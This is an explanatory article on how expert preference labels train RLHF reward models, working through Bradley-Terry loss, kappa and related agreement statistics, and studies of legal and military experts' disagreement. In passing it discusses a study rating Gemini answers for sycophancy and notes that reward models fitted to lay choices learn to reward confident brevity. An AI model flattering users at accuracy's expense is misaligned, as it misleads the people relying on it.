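# Why expert preference labels are noisy for complex professional work, and what the noise does to reward models

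## What is an expert preference label, and how does it train a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and that mark is called a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of several components of the training that now follows a language model's initial training on internet text.

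An expert preference label records which of two documents someone with professional training in the subject chose. For example, a lawyer might compare two legal memos, or a physician two pieces of clinical advice. Qualified experts often disagree about the same pair. Some of this disagreement is random error, as when a rater skims a page or tires late in the day, and such mistakes average out over many labels. Some is systematic, because raters differ in stable ways. If one lawyer always wants a firm recommendation and another always wants every risk spelled out, collecting more labels won't make them agree. The reward model receives both kinds of disagreement in the same form, as records that someone chose A or B.

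### One label's path through training

Suppose a tenant asks whether she can end a commercial lease early. A language model writes two memos. Memo A is two pages long and recommends serving notice now. Memo B is five pages long, analyzes how the landlord might respond, and recommends negotiating first. A property lawyer reads both and picks A.

The expert may be able to record more than which memo she prefers. Lambert describes rating scales of five or eight steps, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a plain choice before training. This discards how strongly she preferred one memo, along with her reasons (perhaps A was clearer but overlooked a break clause). The resulting training example contains only the request, the chosen memo and the rejected memo.

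Some developers get more pairs from each reading. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose training method became the standard. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking produced a comparison for every possible pair. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, all based on one rater's judgment.

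The reward model is usually a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, which is the score for a memo given the request. They then train the model until chosen memos tend to score higher than rejected ones.

The lawyer isn't involved in the next stage. The language model writes memos in reply to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring memos more likely. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 requests with no human labels, so the raters' preferences could influence the language model only through the reward model's scores.

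Developers do put a brake on the process. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and subtracted a penalty from each score:

R = r − β · log(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to the text, p_old is the probability that its starting version assigned, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In their largest final model, β was 0.05 and the logarithm averaged 14, so the penalty lowered the average summary's score by about 0.7 points. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but it doesn't correct scores that were already wrong.

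### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Fitting scores to choices requires some assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The logistic function, σ, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap in points between two players used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) draws the same comparison. Adding ten points to every memo's score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

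For each labeled pair, training then tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Say the reward model currently gives memo A a score of 1.2 and memo B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a lawyer will choose A 69% of the time. If she does choose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If she chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the two scores toward each other with more than twice the force. The same sum for other gaps:

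| Score gap (A minus B) | Predicted chance of choosing A | Loss if the rater chooses A | Loss if the rater chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A label that contradicts a confident prediction costs the most, which is why mistaken labels can do real damage to a reward model.

When several experts label the same pair, the loss can account for their disagreement. If ten lawyers compare the two memos and seven choose A, the total loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, where the predicted chance of choosing A is 70%. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even if the labeler found the choice close. Developers often have only one label per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected just one so that they could cover more comparisons with the same effort. A reward model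 trained this way has to generalize from similar pairs to learn that experts would disagree about a particular pair.

To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one option is plainly better. The predicted probability that a rater prefers either option therefore cannot exceed 95%. The standard loss has no term for random answers.

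### From contractors to professionals

RLHF began with tasks that almost anyone could judge. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on behavior that people can recognize but may not be able to demonstrate, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. Their contractors read one or two sentences describing the task, watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds, and typically judged each pair within three to five seconds.

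The early work on language used the same sort of rater. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit forums that the general public could follow and limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, or a few dozen words. Their raters agreed with each other 72% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the screening process favored people who agreed with the researchers' own labels. Ouyang and colleagues report that these contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate, unscreened group did so 77.3% of the time.

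Those raw percentages include agreement that would occur by chance, which Fleiss' kappa, a common statistic for groups of raters, corrects for. They also come from short texts on everyday subjects.

Two developments since then have changed what developers need human raters for. Language models became better than most people at writing answers to ordinary requests, and Lambert reports that in academic work, preference labels generated by models now perform about as well as human ones. Developers also found that when software can check an answer, they can train on the result of the check directly. For example, software can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether every sentence in a poem starts with the letter g as requested. Lambert says people remain essential at the limit of what models can do and for establishing what counts as correct.

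Legal and clinical work falls in that remainder. RLHF originally assumed that raters know good work when they see it, which no longer holds when non-specialists judge this kind of work. A layperson can see that one memo is shorter and more confident than another, but not that it relies on a repealed statute. A reward model fitted to her choices would learn to score confidence and brevity highly, and a language model trained with it would produce more of both. Developers therefore hire professionals, who cost more and read more slowly but can spot errors like the repealed statute.

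They can't supply an answer key. Some parts of a memo have right answers, such as whether a cited case exists or when a notice period ends. But the overall choice between two competent memos depends on how much risk this tenant should carry, what to leave out, and how firmly to advise on an unsettled point. The outcome doesn't settle the choice either, since the landlord may give way for reasons unrelated to the advice, and a patient may recover after a poor recommendation. When two lawyers disagree about the memos, the developer can't look up the answer and can only ask more lawyers.

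### What the procedure assumes about the rater

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind training on preference labels: the rater has a preference between the outputs, the labeling task captures that preference, and combining labels recovers the true signal when raters differ. They regard the first two as true to varying degrees, and as reasonable when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views.

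Raters have to give an answer even when they have no preference. In PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In about a fifth of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This is weak evidence about a property lawyer comparing lease memos, because she has spent years forming views on such documents, while few people have views on how to answer "Hello". But a long memo gives her far more to weigh, and if one memo is clearer and the other more cautious, her preference may depend on which quality she noticed last. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, meaning a judgment formed on the spot. It carries some information but may be different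 a week later.

Asking people for the same preference in two ways can test whether the task captures it. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people in a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies, once by scoring each reply separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two. The same person's answers matched exactly only 60% of the time. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a choice in the other. Outright reversals made up about 12%. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined. Even so, changing the form of the question clearly changed the labels, since the raters and replies stayed the same.

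The rater is also not the person who needs the work. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to guess what users meant by their requests and might have guessed wrong. A lawyer who has never met the tenant has to guess too. She will imagine a client based on her own practice, and another lawyer will imagine a different one. Each may be consistent from one week to the next, so re-testing them would not reveal the problem.

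The summarization project offers some evidence that combining several raters' labels reduces noise, at least on easy material. Where several raters had judged the same pair, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to what purely random error would produce. If raters and researchers each pick the better summary 83% of the time and err independently, any two of them agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three raters agrees with a researcher 78% of the time. This is only a rough check, because it treats every pair as equally hard, which they weren't. But the researchers had made this result likely by writing down what makes a good summary and training the raters to apply it. If a developer trained cardiologists to apply its own standard in the same way, it would lose the expert judgment it hired them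 for.

Errors can also lean in one direction, and then they don't cancel out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Dropping the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. They leave open whether this would improve a reward model.

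The Bradley-Terry model fits the same score gap whether experts share a slight preference or consistently disagree. If seven of ten lawyers chose memo A, perhaps all ten think A slightly better, and each would pick it seven times in ten. Or perhaps seven would pick A every time and three would pick B every time, because they advise different kinds of client. The best-fitting gap is 0.85 in both cases, and more labels make the estimate more precise. In the first case the gap measures a judgment the lawyers share, but in the second it depends on which lawyers the developer hired, and would shift if the developer hired ten different ones.

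## How is agreement among experts measured?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, which is how often two people who judged the same comparison chose the same winner. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, but they would have agreed 50% of the time by tossing coins, so only the other 22.6 points reflect anything they saw in the answers.

Chance agreement is even higher when one label is common. Suppose a developer always shows the newer model's memo as memo A, and two lawyers each choose A in 90% of comparisons. If both stopped reading and chose A at random 90% of the time, they would both pick A in 81% of comparisons and both pick B in 1%. They would agree 82% of the time, though their labels would contain no information about the memos.

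### Fleiss' kappa, step by step

Kappa statistics measure agreement after subtracting the amount expected by chance. Jacob Cohen proposed the first in 1960, for a fixed pair of raters. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended the idea to larger groups. Every item must receive the same number of labels, but different people can label different items, which suits a developer who sends each comparison to whichever lawyers are free. In Fleiss's example, six raters assigned each of 30 psychiatric patients to one of five diagnostic categories.

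Suppose four experts judge five pairs of memos, and memo A receives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 votes. The calculation starts with agreement on each pair. Four experts form six possible twosomes, and P_i is the share of twosomes that agree about pair i. If a experts choose A and b choose B, out of n experts in total:

P_i = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

| Pair of memos | Votes for A | Votes for B | Twosomes that agree | P_i |
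|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 of 6 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 1.000 |

Mean agreement, P, is the average of the last column, or 0.667. The evenly split pair still has agreement above zero, because the two experts who chose A agree with each other, as do the two who chose B.

Chance agreement, Pe, comes from the pooled labels. The experts gave 20 labels, of which 10 were A and 10 were B, so each label has a share of 0.5. Two labels drawn at random from that pool would both be A with probability 0.5 × 0.5, and both be B with the same probability:

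Pe = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5

With more than two categories, each one adds its own squared share. Kappa then compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible above chance:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.667 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.33

Kappa is 1 when experts agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. These experts got a third of the way from 0 to 1. A negative kappa means that experts agreed less often than chance would predict. If these experts had split two against two on all five pairs, their kappa would have been −0.33. By the same formula, the InstructGPT contractors' 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, assuming there were no ties and neither position won more often than the other.

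Five pairs are far too few to trust the result. If the four experts had tossed coins, their kappa would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so 0.33 is weak evidence that they agree more often than they would by chance. With 500 pairs, the standard deviation would be about 0.02, and a kappa of 0.1 would be clearly above chance even though the experts barely agreed. The encyclopedia article *Fleiss's kappa* therefore warns against taking a statistically significant kappa as a sign of good agreement.

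### Statistics for other kinds of label

Fleiss' kappa suits labels in unordered categories, such as "A" and "B". Researchers use other statistics for other types of labels or groups of raters.

| Statistic | When researchers use it |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters label every item. The chance level comes from each rater's own label shares, so the formula allows one rater to choose A more often than the other. |
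| Krippendorff's alpha | Some labels are missing, or the labels lie on an ordered or numerical scale. It works with any number of raters. |
| Intraclass correlation | Raters give numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the documents. |
| Kendall's W | Several raters rank the same set of documents. It runs from 0, for no overall agreement, to 1, for identical rankings. |

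These families overlap. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) describes a version of kappa that is the intraclass correlation applied to category labels, and a weighted version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.

### Skewed labels

The correction for chance can push kappa to zero when raters agree almost completely. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested whether AI assistants know when to act on a user's remembered preferences. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of the situations written for the test, and their answers to five questions produced very different kappas:

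| Question | Labels compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply here? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Are the two situations a fair comparison? | 200 | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Does the user still hold the preference? | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Is this reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

The annotators agreed slightly more often on the second question than on the first, yet kappa fell from nearly 1 to 0. The preference was meant to apply in half the situations, so the labels for the first question were close to balanced and chance agreement was about 50%. On the second question, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so chance agreement was 99.5%, the same as their observed agreement.

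The third question shows what affected kappa. One annotator rejected three requests and the other rejected six, but they never rejected the same one. Two people rejecting requests at random at those rates would have agreed 97.77% of the time. Both annotators could recognize an ordinary request, but the labels contain no evidence that they agreed on what made a request bad. On the fourth question, both gave the same answer every time, so chance agreement was 100% and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

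In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to analyze freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students, all trained in the court's case law, checked whether each analysis contained the four steps of the court's legal test. They disagreed about only 11 of 240 steps, and average pairwise agreement was 97%, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.14. The students also rated the quality of the analysis on two five-point scales. Most of their scores were 4 or 5, and they were within a point of each other about nine times in ten, but Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.1.

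Raina and colleagues call the low kappa values an artifact of labels that are nearly all the same. They are right that a kappa of 0.14 doesn't show the students were careless, but 97% agreement doesn't show much either. The study's averages imply that the students marked a step as missing only 13 times in 720 labels. Each of the 11 disagreements accounts for at least one of those marks, so there was no step that all three marked as missing. The study therefore doesn't show whether they could reliably spot an omission, which is what a client would hire a lawyer to do. Some statisticians prefer alternatives such as Gwet's AC1, which falls less than kappa when labels are skewed, but no formula can make up for so few examples of missing steps.

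Developers can avoid the problem for preference labels by shuffling the order of the answers, because "A" and "B" are only positions on a screen. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared human labels with the verdicts of 21 LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare outputs. One of their test sets, RewardBench, by default puts the better answer in position A every time. An LLM judge that finds the better answer 95% of the time then has a chance agreement of 95% too, so its kappa is zero. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

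Easy comparisons inflate kappa even with shuffling. Suppose the developer in the worked example adds five pairs in which one memo is plainly incompetent, and all four experts choose the other. If the good memo is in position A three times and position B twice, kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.66, even though the experts disagree just as much about the original five pairs. A kappa for legal memos therefore means little unless the reader knows how close the memos were in quality.

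### Finer scales and verbal bands

Kappa usually falls when raters use a finer scale. If one lawyer marks "A is slightly better" and another marks "A is much better", they agree that A is better, but on a five-step scale unweighted kappa counts this as complete disagreement. Chance agreement also falls when there are more categories, which by itself would raise kappa, but actual agreement tends to fall further.

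In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had five raters judge 73 answers from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to please its user at the expense of accuracy. Each rater judged both whether an answer was sycophantic and how sycophantic it was, from 1 to 5. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters was 0.58 for the yes-or-no judgment, but only 0.21 for the 1-to-5 rating. The first figure leaves out one pair of raters, whose kappa was undefined because one of them gave the same label to every answer they shared. Counting that pair's kappa as zero lowers the average to 0.52. The panel was small and far from independent, since it included Keough and three members of his family. However, the same panel produced both figures, so those ties don't readily explain the drop.

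A developer should therefore calculate kappa on the labels used in training. Agreement about which memo won is the right measure if the reward model is trained only on the winner. If the model is trained on the size of the preference, that measure will make the labels look more reliable than they are.

Measured agreement also depends on whether annotators are compared on single judgments or on whole sets of them. In PairPref, the annotators agreed about 88% of individual replies, but each situation came with four replies, and they approved exactly the same set in only 62% of situations. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when LLM judges labeled the ways in which AI coding agents had failed to check their own work. They used Fleiss' kappa to decide when to stop revising the label definitions, but when three LLM judges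 applied the final definitions to 249 cases, they chose identical sets of labels in only 104. Two lawyers who agree on 90% of individual criteria would agree on all eight criteria for a memo only 43% of the time if their disagreements were independent.

Researchers often translate kappa into words using bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977. The usual version calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These cutoffs are conventions, and reference works differ on them. A kappa of 0.80 is "substantial" in *Fleiss's kappa* but "almost perfect" in *Fleiss' kappa*. The bands also don't account for skewed labels or the number of categories. Agreement among Keough's raters was "moderate" on one scale and "fair" on the other. The PairPref annotators agreed 99.5% of the time on one question, but their kappa for it would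 fall below the "fair" band.

### How large is the gap between raw agreement and kappa?

Norman and colleagues report both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa for 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers that people had labeled A, B or tie. The judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa.

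Their explanation is that MT-Bench has a balanced mix of labels, and that balance raises chance agreement, which they put at about one third. This gets the effect of balance backwards. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared label shares when both raters use the labels equally often, and that sum is smallest when the shares are equal. Three equal categories give 0.33, while shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give 0.82. Subtracting kappa from raw agreement also shows how large the gap should be:

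P − κ = (1 − P) × Pe / (1 − Pe)

If chance agreement is one third, the gap between percent agreement and kappa is half the rate of disagreement. An LLM judge that matched people 85% of the time would have a kappa of 0.78 and a gap of 7.5 points. The gap could not exceed 33.3 points for any LLM judge performing at chance level or better, but it did for all 21 judges.

A more likely cause is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons that people called ties from the match rate, but apparently include them in kappa. Suppose people call a fifth of the comparisons ties, and an LLM judge never does. If the judge matches them on 85% of the rest, it matches them on 68% of all comparisons. If people and the judge each choose A as often as B, chance agreement is 40% and kappa is 0.47, close to the values in the study.

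RewardBench has no ties, and its gaps between raw agreement and kappa are much smaller. With shuffled positions, chance agreement is about 50%, so the gap should roughly equal the rate of disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the LLM judge with the highest kappa, disagreed with the human labels 4.4% of the time and had a gap of 5.9 points. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement is still sound, as long as both figures cover the same items.

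### What kappa cannot show

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if four lawyers all overlook that a memo relies on a repealed statute. Norman and colleagues found a clear case of consistent error in a small language model, Qwen 3 8B. When they repeated the same comparisons, its verdicts hardly changed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 across runs. But when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favored one position about 69% of the time.

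Raina and colleagues similarly conclude that LLM judges of legal analysis were consistent but not a valid substitute for people. Three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the law students did about how thoroughly the model had covered each step (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the students' scores were so noisy. By the standard correction for unreliable measurements, even a perfect LLM judge would have correlated with their average at only about 0.48.

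Researchers can also raise kappa by choosing which raters to include. An earlier version of Keough's paper reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, which he has since withdrawn because he could not reproduce it. The figure appears to have come from three raters and 18 answers, after he excluded a fourth rater who agreed with no one. Excluding such a rater raises kappa whether the rater is careless or is competent and holds a minority view, but it makes the labels more accurate only if the rater is careless.

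Kappa also does not separate random error from systematic disagreement. In the worked example, suppose memo A is always the bolder of the two, and the case for boldness weakens from pair 1 to pair 5. The least cautious expert chooses A in the first four pairs, the next in the first three, the next in the first two, and the most cautious only in the first. This produces the votes in the table. Each expert applies a stable standard and would choose the same way next month. But four experts who share one standard and sometimes misread a memo could produce the same vote counts, with a different person dissenting each time. Fleiss' formula uses only the number of votes for each memo, so kappa is 0.33 in both cases.

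If all the disagreement among experts is random error, a developer can convert kappa into a flip rate, the probability that a label is the opposite of the one an ideal rater would give. That conversion makes no sense for a panel made up of two groups that consistently want different things. To find out which situation applies, the developer needs to record who gave each label and ask the same experts to judge some of the pairs again, after long enough that they no longer remember their first answers. Random mistakes should change between rounds, while stable differences in judgment should reappear with the same experts on the same sides.

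## How often do professionals disagree about the same long piece of work?

In five studies from 2025 and 2026, four on law and one on military planning, several trained people independently judged the same long documents. Their agreement ranged from 0.36 to 0.64 on statistics where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Those figures describe different tasks, so ranking them would be a mistake. An expert can choose the better of two documents, score one document as a whole, or mark whether it meets a single criterion. Suppose one lawyer gives memo A 8 out of 10 and memo B 6, while a colleague gives them 5 and 3. Their scores differ by three points on each memo, yet both would choose A. They could also agree on every item in a checklist and still choose different memos if one cares more about clarity and the other about caution.

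### Scoring a whole document

The clearest evidence of how experts disagree comes from a mock Thai bar examination in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026). Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and model answers, and scored essays from 0 to 10 under the Council's official grading regulation. They had no practice round to align their standards, because ordinary bar grading doesn't include one.

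In the first phase, eight language models and 42 students and practitioners answered the examination questions. Each of the three examiners marked all 50 answers to one question, without knowing that any came from a machine. In the second phase, the examiners scored a sample of the answers the others had marked, so that all three had marked the same 15.

Krippendorff's alpha for those 15 answers was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.71. Most of the disagreement came from three answers to one question. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the statutory provision that decided the case, and the regulation sets no score for that omission. Examiner A gave them 1, 1 and 2, Examiner B gave them 7, 7 and 6, and Examiner C gave them 8, 7 and 6.5. Without those three answers, alpha rises to 0.73.

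General strictness doesn't explain the split. On the other 12 answers, A's average score was 5.5, compared with about 6.3 for B and 6.1 for C. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the examiners held two coherent readings of the regulation. A applied the stricter reading all three times, which is consistent with their conclusion, but one examiner's scores on three answers are too few to estimate how many other Thai examiners would do the same.

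The effect of such a split on preference labels would depend on which answers are compared. If a contested answer were paired with one that all three examiners would score 5, A would choose the one scored 5 and the other two would not. But if a developer paired two of the contested answers, the disagreement would mostly disappear, because each examiner gave both answers similar scores.

Reviewers' scores were further apart for German law examinations. For a benchmark of legal reasoning, *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected 45 solutions to legal cases. People wrote 15 unaided and 15 with AI help, and language models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers from a pool of five scored each solution out of 100 without knowing who or what had written it. The reviewers were less senior than the Thai examiners, since the study places them at about the level of law students near their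 first state examination.

On average, the highest and lowest of three reviewers' marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart. If reviewers' marks follow a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. With a pass mark of 50, about one reviewer in four would then fail a solution that would average 60 over many reviewers.

Nagl and colleagues describe this spread as comparable to the one in a 2024 study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders all marked the same 15 beginners' law examinations. On the German 18-point scale, the average gap between the highest and lowest mark was 6.47 points in Hufeld's study and 5.2 in BenGER. However, this gap grows with the number of graders, and BenGER had only three per answer. Converting the gaps to standard deviations gives about 1.7 points for Hufeld's graders and 3.1 for BenGER's, so the BenGER reviewers differed from each other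 nearly twice as much.

The intraclass correlation in BenGER was 0.63 for a single reviewer. Averaging three reviewers raised it to 0.84. It also varied with the kind of solution:

| Who wrote the solution | Intraclass correlation, single reviewer |
|---|---|
| People working unaided | 0.71 |
| People working with AI | 0.46 |
| Language models | 0.69 |

This statistic falls when documents are close in quality, even if reviewers are just as careful. AI help may have made the solutions more similar in quality, but with 15 of each kind, the drop could also be due to chance.

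*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from law examinations at the University of Zurich. Three legal experts scored 50 randomly drawn answers from 0 to 10 after brief instructions on using the scale. All three had Swiss master's degrees in law and had finished or were working on doctorates. Their scores for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. The correlation between pairs of experts averaged 0.70, but weighted kappa averaged 0.49. Fan and colleagues call this substantial agreement, although a kappa of 0.49 is usually classed as moderate.

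The two figures differ because correlation doesn't reflect differences in strictness. An expert who always scores two points below a colleague correlates with her perfectly, but weighted kappa counts the two points as disagreement. If the experts spread their scores equally widely, a gap in average strictness of just under one standard deviation would be enough to explain a weighted kappa of 0.49 alongside a correlation of 0.70. That gap wouldn't affect a preference label, since a strict expert and a lenient one can still prefer the same piece of work.

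### Choosing between two documents

None of the five studies collected preference labels, but the scores give some idea of how often the experts would have agreed on them. If two experts' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, and someone draws two documents at random, the chance that both experts prefer the same one is:

P(same choice) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

For the LEXAM experts, a correlation of 0.70 implies 75% agreement. For BenGER, using the intraclass correlation of 0.63 in place of ρ gives 72% agreement, or 65% using the 0.46 for solutions written with AI help. If the order of the documents is shuffled, agreement of 65% to 75% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. JudgmentBench, described in the section on rubrics, reports 66.2% agreement.

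These estimates are close to the 72% to 73% agreement among the contractors who compared short summaries and chatbot answers for OpenAI, but legal analysis may still be harder to compare. The formula assumes a random pair, which will often contain one good answer and one poor one. In RLHF, the two documents usually answer the same request and often come from the same model, so they are likely to be closer in quality, and experts would probably agree less often than these estimates.

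### Marking a single criterion

Experts have less to judge when they check a document against one written criterion, because they don't have to decide how much each strength or weakness matters. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on open-ended questions of US law. Practicing attorneys wrote pass-or-fail criteria for each question, such as whether the answer cites a particular authority. To check their LLM judges, the researchers had three attorneys mark 341 criteria across 45 answers. The attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.644. A majority of the attorneys passed 67.7% of the criteria, so the labels weren't skewed enough to make kappa misleading.

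It isn't entirely clear what the 83.4% measures. The main text describes it as agreement between attorneys and the majority verdict, while a table caption describes it as agreement between pairs of attorneys. These would be very different results:

| If 83.4% is the agreement between... | Criteria that divided the panel | Agreement between two attorneys | Approximate kappa between two attorneys |
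|---|---|---|---|
| pairs of attorneys | 25% | 83% | 0.62 |
| each attorney and the majority | 50% | 67% | 0.24 |

The caption is more likely to be right, because it describes false positives and false negatives as undefined for the attorneys, which makes sense only if the comparison has no reference verdict. The table's kappa of 0.62, a rough calculation from the majority's pass rate, is also close to the published 0.644.

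Even on that reading, the figure probably overstates agreement on legal work in general. The researchers included a question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on, and at least one other attorney reviewed each question. They deliberately left out work that depends on strategy, client counseling or drafting choices. A memo advising a tenant whether to serve notice or negotiate would be largely outside the benchmark.

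Military planners agreed less. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mission analysis, the stage of planning at which a staff works through many documents to define the problem. Four planners with credentials in joint military education each marked 19 criteria on 10 briefs, for 190 verdicts per planner. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, and Cohen's kappa for pairs of planners ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. The panel split two against two in 26 of the 190 cases.

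The planners didn't have the source documents, so their disagreement was about whether the text satisfied a written requirement, not about the facts of the scenario. For example, one criterion requires a brief to bring out the tension between protecting civilians now and a possible later order to change the regime. If a brief mentions both tasks without quite saying that they conflict, a planner must decide whether that is enough.

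Some of the disagreement came from the form. A minority of the criteria described mistakes, and for those a "pass" meant the brief had made the mistake. The planners agreed less on these criteria because of this reversed meaning, according to their notes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected 13 criteria whose wording was backwards. Clearer instructions could remove this kind of disagreement without changing anyone's professional judgment.

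*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) describes how the company Redpine planned for disagreement before collecting labels to evaluate its own scientific search product. Three biomedical experts with PhD-level training marked whether each answer stated, contradicted or failed to address the claims in an answer key. All three labeled a shared set of 22 questions, and each saw eight screens a second time. Repeating screens makes it possible to separate an expert's own inconsistency from her disagreement with colleagues, which isn't possible with any of the legal panels' agreement figures.

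Dorm and Vesterbacka also set minimum levels of Krippendorff's alpha before the experts began. They required 0.80 for whether an answer stated a claim, and 0.667 for the choice among all three labels. None of the overall figures from the legal and planning panels reaches 0.667, although most of those panels used other statistics. In a separate exercise, the company's experts rated the relevance of search results for 115 questions, but only 25 had a second judge. The labels for the other 90 don't show how often another expert would have disagreed.

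### Does agreement fall as documents get longer?

A long document with many parts gives experts more to disagree about, so one might expect agreement to fall with length. The main results are:

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 3 Thai bar examiners | 15 essay answers, whole score from 0 to 10 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.36 |
| Nagl and colleagues | 3 reviewers per solution, from a pool of 5 | 45 German case solutions, whole score from 0 to 100 | Intraclass correlation 0.63 |
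| Fan and colleagues | 3 legal experts | 50 law examination answers, whole score from 0 to 10 | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Drozdov and colleagues | 3 US attorneys | 341 criteria across 45 legal research answers | Cohen's kappa 0.644 |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 4 military planners | 190 criteria across 10 planning briefs | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |

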